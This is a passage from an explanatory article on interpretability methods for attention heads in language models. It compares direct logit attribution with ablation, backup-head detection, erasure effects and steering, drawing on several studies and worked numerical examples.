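| Nothing | 2 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |

Removing A lowers the output by 1, removing B leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 2. In the intact model, B and C have the same measurements. Each writes 1, removing either one leaves the output at 2, and the gradient is zero for both because a small change in either has no effect on the output. Any score that uses only these measurements must rank B and C equally. They differ only after A is removed, when removing B lowers the output by 1 and removing C still leaves it unchanged.

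*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to search for backups. The researcher supplies a set of main heads. The method then removes each remaining head once from the intact model and once from the model without the main heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. Without subtracting the effect in the intact model, heads that are important in both conditions could rank highly even though they aren't backups. Gong and colleagues measure each effect as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so they don't have to choose a rival token.

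On the prompts tested for the indirect object task, the intact GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

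To judge the rankings, Gong and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers, without subtracting | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

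Most of the benefit comes from comparing the two conditions. Comparing a gradient method's results across them gave 0.938, almost as good as removing each head. Simply measuring how much each head's direct contribution grew gave 0.971, although this requires knowing the two names in advance.

The test favours methods that examine the model after the name movers are removed, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Methods that use only the intact model can therefore be expected to score low. The gap between 0.758 and 0.941 is more informative, because both scores come from methods that remove the name movers first.

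Gong and colleagues also tested whether the ranking reflected general disruption rather than the loss of the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing one of the 16 best-matched sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of only 0.40, compared with 0.941 for the name movers. Freezing the normalisation raised the name movers' score to 0.983, so rescaling wasn't the cause either.

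Removing the name movers while holding the top eight heads on the list at their original outputs tests whether those eight repair the model. In this test, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held instead and 0.27 when random heads were. Some of the selected heads might affect the task in other ways, so the larger fall doesn't mean the method found better backups.

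Other tests gave weaker support. Removing the selected heads along with the name movers should have about the same effect as removing the known backups with them, but the resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart. Using random heads instead of the selected ones gave a gap of 1.24, which is not much worse, although the selected heads matched the known backups more closely on the full set of predictions. Across 12 other sets of prompts and main heads, the rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method seems good at finding the known backups in GPT-2 small, but its ability to find unknown ones elsewhere is much less certain. It also finds backups only for the heads that the researcher thought to remove.

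### Erasure can mislead direct scores

DLA gives a dormant backup head a low score even though the head could matter. Conversely, it overstates an earlier head's contribution when a later head erases what that head wrote. The middle layers may have already used the earlier head's vector, but DLA still projects it onto the answer as if it had reached the final layer intact.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. To track how much of a head's output b remains in the stream r, they calculate

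projection ratio = (r · b) / ‖b‖²

Suppose a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 3). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the output is fully present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio drops to 0.1. The later head's own ratio is −0.9, so it removed nine tenths of what the first head wrote.

On 300 random samples of the model's training data, the ratio for head 0.2 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

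These six heads might have written in that direction whatever head 0.2 did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The heads could still attend to the same positions, but they could no longer copy what head 0.2 had written there. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading head 0.2's output.

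They then measured how erasure affects DLA. At every position in 30 texts, they calculated each head's contribution to the difference between the model's top two predictions. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading head 0.2's output. The erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.702 with head 0.2's scores, and on average they cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's score.

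If head 0.2 has a score of 1.0, the heads that erase its output typically have a combined score of about −0.61 from doing so. These scores mostly reflect a vector that head 0.2 adds to the residual stream and the later heads remove, though they make it look as if one head strongly promotes a token and the others oppose it. The scores still add up to the logit difference, but they are misleading individually. Removing head 0.2 would also stop the erasure, so the self-repair formula would count the 0.61 as repair even though no other component had taken over the head's function.

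To show how this could mislead a researcher, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with head 0.2's output, and wrote prompts that the model completes with them. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Head 0.2 has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". But when they gave the head input from unrelated texts, its score barely changed, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a lot, so head 0.2 wasn't using the sentence to predict "bottom".

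This last test doesn't detect erasure by itself, because a head that always wrote the same vector would pass it even if the whole vector remained at the end and raised "bottom" on every prompt. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios. Janiak and colleagues chose the four prompts to produce misleading scores, and they studied one head in one small model, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

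They recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers. If a head always pushes towards "bottom", it gets a positive score when "bottom" is right and "top" is the alternative, and a negative score when they are swapped. Averaging over both kinds of prompt cancels that constant push.

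## How far the measures agree, and what a high score supports

A head's DLA score can differ from the effect of ablating it, because later components and the final scale respond to the change. The score predicts the effect well if this response is small. If the response is larger, the score still ranks heads correctly as long as the response offsets roughly the same fraction of every head's score. The architecture guarantees neither condition, so researchers need to compare the two measures on the model and prompts they are studying.

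### Agreement on everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found close agreement on puzzles about everyday events. In one puzzle, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the model must say whether the soup gets colder or warmer. People and language models both often choose "warmer", although the soup isn't on the stove.

To find the heads behind such answers, Studdiford and Lupyan changed one detail of a puzzle at a time. Some changes, such as moving the soup to the stove, reversed the right answer, while others, such as replacing the soup with stew, left it the same. Activation patching then shows which kind of change each head responds to. Patching 2,730 pairs of puzzles takes a lot of compute, so they estimated the effects with DLA, which let them cover more models. They also compared DLA with real ablations of the same heads and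 report a very strong correlation.

The measures can correlate strongly even if the effect sizes differ. If later layers offset half of every head's direct effect, the correlation would be perfect, but DLA would overstate each head's total effect by a factor of two. A few heads with large effects can also dominate a correlation across hundreds of heads that do almost nothing.

This matters little for the study's main result, because Studdiford and Lupyan needed DLA only to produce a reasonable shortlist of heads, which they then tested by zeroing them. Zeroing the heads that responded most to irrelevant details made Gemma-4-12B's answers less like people's than zeroing random heads did.

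### Disagreement on sign errors

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a preprint, studied mathematical solutions that go wrong because the model writes a plus where it needs a minus, or the reverse. They fed each model its own solution up to the token before the wrong sign and measured the sign's lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other. If nothing else responds, zeroing a head should lower the lead by its direct score. These are some of the heads they tested:

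| Model and head | Task | Direct score | Change in lead after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 36.33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 on a second run |
| Phi-4, 36.33 | Integration by parts | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 on a second run |
| Mistral Small, 38.7 | Integration by parts | +0.87 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, 77.44 | Determinants | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3 27B, 60.4 | Integration by parts | −0.01 | +0.51 |

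(They replaced the Qwen head's output with an average and zeroed the others. Except for Phi-4, the scores and the ablations come from different sets of errors.)

Head 36.33 has a higher direct score than any MLP layer in Phi-4, yet ablating it barely changes the lead. On determinants, later components would have had to make up 2.43 of the 2.89 logits in the first run and all of them in the second. Self-repair could do this, but a simpler explanation may be that the procedure differed between the runs. Zeroing the same head on the same prompts should give almost the same number every time, but the effect changed from −0.46 to +0.01. The effect would also be close to zero if the second run failed to remove the head. Checking that the head's direct score falls to zero in the ablated run would rule out that failure.

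Other heads might also do the same job as 36.33. Agarwal and colleagues did not remove Phi-4's heads jointly, because removing them one at a time had such small effects, but the effects would also be small if the heads were redundant. One intervention lowered Phi-4's lead on determinants by 6.70 logits, but it both subtracted the part of the MLP outputs that distinguishes minus from plus and zeroed some of the late attention. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, so a group of heads could still matter.

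In Gemma, the direct scores are too low. Heads 60.4 and 60.5 both have direct scores near zero, but zeroing 60.4 raised the lead of the wrong sign by 0.51, so that head normally works against the error, and zeroing 60.5 lowered the lead by 0.45. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both heads act through the MLP layers that follow. The low scores could also come from the projection used to compute them. Gemma 3 normalises an attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and a projection that skips this step would put the heads on the wrong scale.

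Agarwal and colleagues' result may differ from Studdiford and Lupyan's partly because the two studies compared different heads. Agarwal and colleagues ablated between 5 and 12 heads per model, mostly chosen for their direct scores. If DLA overstates some heads and understates others, the overstated ones will tend to rank highest. The two measures could then correlate well across all heads but still disagree badly about the highest-scoring ones.

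### When the measures should agree

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced one disagreement to the layers that caused it. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and edited the activation of one MLP neuron just before the answer, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so it could affect the second digit only through internal state the model had kept.

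Huang and Liu then replaced attention outputs in layer 33 while the model processed the first digit. In one experiment they replaced a single head's output, and in another they replaced the outputs of the other heads together. The two replacements had similar direct contributions and both restored 17, but their final effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119 nats. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLP layers fixed, the difference shrank to 0.0025 nats, so almost all of it had come from how those two layers responded.

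The researchers chose this prompt because the edit changed the answer. Only one of twelve new wordings met their conditions for repeating the test. Holding the MLP outputs fixed reduced the difference for that wording too. The experiment shows how similar direct contributions can lead to different final effects, but not how often this happens.

The measures are more likely to agree on late heads, because fewer components can respond to their output. But depth alone isn't enough, as layer 60 of Gemma's 62 layers and layer 36 of Phi-4's 40 show. The layers after the head must also do little to suppress, replace or build on its output.

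Some disagreements arise because the two methods measure different quantities. For example, a study might compare DLA at the final position with ablation at every position, or compare a raw DLA score with an ablation that replaces the head's output with an average instead of zero. The methods are more likely to agree when they measure a logit difference than when they measure a single logit.

### Heads that matter for a different reason

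A head can have a high score and a large ablation effect and still not do what a researcher thinks it does. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found this problem in prompts that teach a task by example, for example eight film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a ninth for the model to label. The model has to recognise which labels are allowed (they call this task recognition) and learn which label goes with which kind of text (task learning).

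An earlier method for finding task-learning heads projects each head's output onto the correct label. This also selects heads that raise every label equally. Those heads help the model stay within the allowed labels but not choose between them.

Yang and colleagues' alternative, Task Subspace Logit Attribution, starts from the subspace spanned by the unembedding directions of all the labels. If P projects a vector onto that subspace, the scores of a head with output h are

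recognition = ‖P h‖

learning = average over wrong labels y′ of h · (u_y − u_y′) / ‖P h‖

where u_y is the direction of the right label. The recognition score measures how much the head writes in the label subspace. The learning score measures how far that part of the output points towards the right label and away from the others.

Suppose the direction of "positive" is (1, 1, 0), that of "negative" is (1, −1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". The label subspace then consists of the first two dimensions, and four imaginary heads score as follows:

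| Head output | DLA, "positive" alone | DLA, "positive" minus "negative" | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B: (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C: (0, 0.01, 5) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| D: (−4, 0, 0) | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

DLA on "positive" alone ranks head A first, although A can't distinguish the labels. The learning score correctly ranks B above A, but so does an ordinary logit difference. The failure that Yang and colleagues report is therefore specific to DLA on a single label.

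The learning and recognition scores also have weaknesses. Head C hardly affects either logit but gets the highest learning score, because dividing by ‖P h‖ removes the size of its contribution. The recognition score ignores sign, so head D, which lowers both labels' logits, gets the same score as head A.

Yang and colleagues found that removing the recognition heads had a different effect from removing the learning heads. They ablated the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of allowed labels by only about 10%. When they instead chose the learning heads by DLA on the right label, removing them did not push the model towards guessing among the labels. The heads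 chosen this way largely overlapped with the recognition heads.

Yang and colleagues also tested the heads' roles by changing the prompts. They first scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no connection between text and label to learn. Removing the learning heads then made little difference, while removing the recognition heads still lowered accuracy a lot. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads had little effect, but removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

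These tests are better evidence about a head's role than either score, because they check a prediction about when the head should stop mattering. The result with new symbols is a little surprising, though, because recognition heads overlap more between datasets than learning heads do, which might suggest that the same heads would recognise 0 and 1.

### When two sets of heads overlap

Ablating a set of heads selected for one function also removes everything else those heads do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, faced this problem when they compared two explanations of how models learn from examples in a prompt. One is based on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, and the other on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task.

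Few heads are in the top group on both measures, but function-vector heads have relatively high induction scores, and induction heads have relatively high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt conclude from their ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

Suppose, for example, that removing 20 induction heads lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, and that five of those heads are also strong function-vector heads. If removing only the other 15 heads lowers accuracy by 2 points, the 15-point drop greatly exaggerates the evidence for induction. The remaining 13 points shouldn't be credited to function vectors either, because the five shared heads may do both jobs, or the two groups may compensate for each other.

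Excluding the shared heads only partly solves the problem, because membership depends on a cutoff. A head that narrowly misses the function-vector group still counts as a pure induction head, even if much of its effect comes from its function vector. The top groups can therefore share few heads while overlapping a lot in function. Yang and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt as having found strong overlap, which is true only of overlap in function.

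Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that induction heads overlap with recognition heads. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top half for learning. Removing the induction heads had much the same effect as removing the recognition heads, in that the model often answered outside the allowed labels. Removing whole heads can't show whether induction itself causes this effect. Testing that would require removing only the induction function from a head and leaving the rest, much as McDougall and colleagues isolated copy suppression in head 10.7.

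Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had already pointed out that in-context learning depends on which heads are missing together and isn't a sum of the heads' separate contributions. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on. Ablating most of the other heads appeared to increase it.

Ablating heads can widen the gap between the loss on early and late tokens even if those heads weren't impairing in-context learning. If ablation raises the loss on early tokens from 4 to 5 and on late tokens from 3 to 3.5, the gap grows from 1 to 1.5, although the model has become worse at predicting both. Olsson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging ordinary prediction leaves more room for the context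 to reduce the loss.

### What an average over prompts hides

Scores averaged over many prompts can also suggest the wrong role. Agarwal and colleagues' clearest examples are MLP layers, but the arithmetic is the same for heads. In Qwen, layer 75 pushed towards minus both when the model wrongly wrote a plus and when it wrongly wrote a minus. Its average direct score was −0.72 on the 104 determinant errors with a plus and +1.74 on the 102 with a minus. The average over all 206 is about +0.50, which wrongly suggests that the layer mildly supports whichever sign the model writes.

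Agarwal and colleagues call a layer like this a stamp. They call a layer an amplifier if it supports whichever sign the model writes. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3 70B is an amplifier, with average scores of +2.99 for plus and +1.13 for minus on the same kind of error.

A component's role can change between tasks and even within one. On determinant errors, Gemma's layer 58 pushed towards minus even when the model wrote a plus, with an average score of −0.98 towards the written sign. It supported the plus on errors in integration by parts, with a score of +0.66, and also when the model correctly wrote a plus in a determinant. Llama's layer 79 and Phi-4's layer 39 remained amplifiers in both tasks.

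Ablation effects can cancel in an average too. Agarwal and colleagues altered five late MLP layers of Mistral Small by removing the part that distinguishes minus from plus. Over 142 determinant errors, the wrong sign's lead fell by only 0.32 on average. It fell by an average of 2.73 in the 66 errors where it was initially at least 2, so it rose by about 1.8 on average in the other 76. The model's preferred sign changed in 11 cases, compared with 4 when they altered random sets of layers. The split doesn't necessarily mean that the layers work differently in the two groups, since any disruption that pulls extreme leads towards the middle would produce a similar pattern.

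A large average effect can also leave nearly every answer unchanged. The same kind of removal in Llama lowered the lead by 7.09 logits on integration errors but changed the preferred sign in only 1 of 21 cases, because the initial lead averaged 14.61. Someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes would care more about how many answers change than how far the lead falls.

### From locating a component to controlling the answer

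Finding where a model produces an answer might seem to show where to intervene to change it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this step by applying the same steering intervention to five models. They took the unembedding direction of minus, subtracted that of plus, adjusted the result for the final normalisation's learned weights and scaled it to length 1. Calling this direction d, they changed the selected MLP layers' outputs to

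h − α (h · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the component of the layer's output along d. The main comparison used α = 3, which reverses that component and doubles its size.

They called an error late if the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. On determinants, combining the errors they used to design the intervention with held-out ones, the results were:

| Model | Errors with a late peak | Wrong minus signs flipped to plus |
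|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 72% | 33 of 84 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80% | 11 of 39 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 |
| Mistral Small | 95% | 62 of 185 |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 6 of 173 |

Across both tasks, between 70% and 100% of errors peaked late in every model, but steering flipped from 4% to 93% of the held-out errors where the model had written a minus. The 93% is imprecise because it represents 13 of only 14 integration errors in Llama. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases, so general disruption is unlikely to have caused the flips. Agarwal and colleagues say Phi-4 resisted steering because its leads were very large, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, and because about 15 late layers write the sign.

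These results extend the finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that locating a fact by causal tracing doesn't predict where editing the weights will work.

The share of late peaks is a weak measure of localisation, however, because it shows when the preference becomes strongest but not which components cause it. Most of the models also peaked late on plain subtraction problems, which they nearly always got right, so a late peak may be normal whenever a model writes a sign. Phi-4's selected layers also failed the ablation test. Removing their contributions along d lowered the lead by 0.19 on held-out determinant errors, while doing the same to random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. The study shows that knowing the depth of a decision isn't enough to control it, but it is weaker evidence about components that have passed a causal test.

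Successful steering didn't isolate the mistake either. In Llama, the intervention that flipped about a third of the wrong minus signs on determinants also broke 131 of 138 correct ones, so it controlled whether the model wrote a minus rather than whether the answer was right.

The components in this study are mainly MLP layers, and no single attention head accounted for the errors, so the results apply to heads only by analogy. A head with a high direct score could still be a poor steering target for the same reasons, such as a large lead or other components that write the same thing.

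### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, roughly in order from those that support the narrowest claims to those that support the broadest. Each row applies only if the experiment was sound.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | On this prompt, the head gave this source position this share of its attention |
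| Direct score | With the final scale fixed, the head's output contributed this much to the chosen logit or logit difference |
| Total effect | Replacing the head's output with this substitute, at these positions, changes the prediction by this much |
| Path effect | Changing what the head sends along this route, with the specified components held fixed, changes the prediction by this much |
| Replicated effect | The total or path effect also occurs on new prompts of the same kind |
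| Task-specific effect | The head matters more for this task than for comparable tasks the model can also do |

A path effect is more specific than a total effect, but it isn't always stronger evidence that the head matters, because effects along other paths can cancel it. The total effect is a more direct measure of whether the model depends on a head.

Replication requires prompts that were not used to choose the heads. Agarwal and colleagues chose heads in Gemma using one set of integration errors. On that set, zeroing head 60.5 lowered the lead by 1.01 and zeroing head 60.4 raised it by 1.36. On new errors, the effects were in the same directions but less than half the size, at 0.45 and 0.51. Before looking at the new data, they had recorded 29 predictions and the criteria for judging them, and 23 passed. Because the criteria were already fixed, it is harder to attribute these successes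 to choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

An effect can replicate without being specific to a task. On new prompts, Huang's five copying heads still had a much larger effect than random heads, but the larger test didn't show that they mattered more for copying than for addition. A claim also has to match the scope of its evidence. For example, the ablations based on Logit-Contribution Scoring support a claim about a group of heads, not about each head individually.

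To show that a head has a particular function, such as copying names, an experiment has to vary the inputs as well as the head. A name-copying head should make "Mary" more likely as the next token when it attends to "Mary", and "John" more likely when it attends to "John". Removing it should do little harm to predictions where the answer isn't a name from the text. If removing it does harm those predictions, the head may still copy names, but it also does something else.
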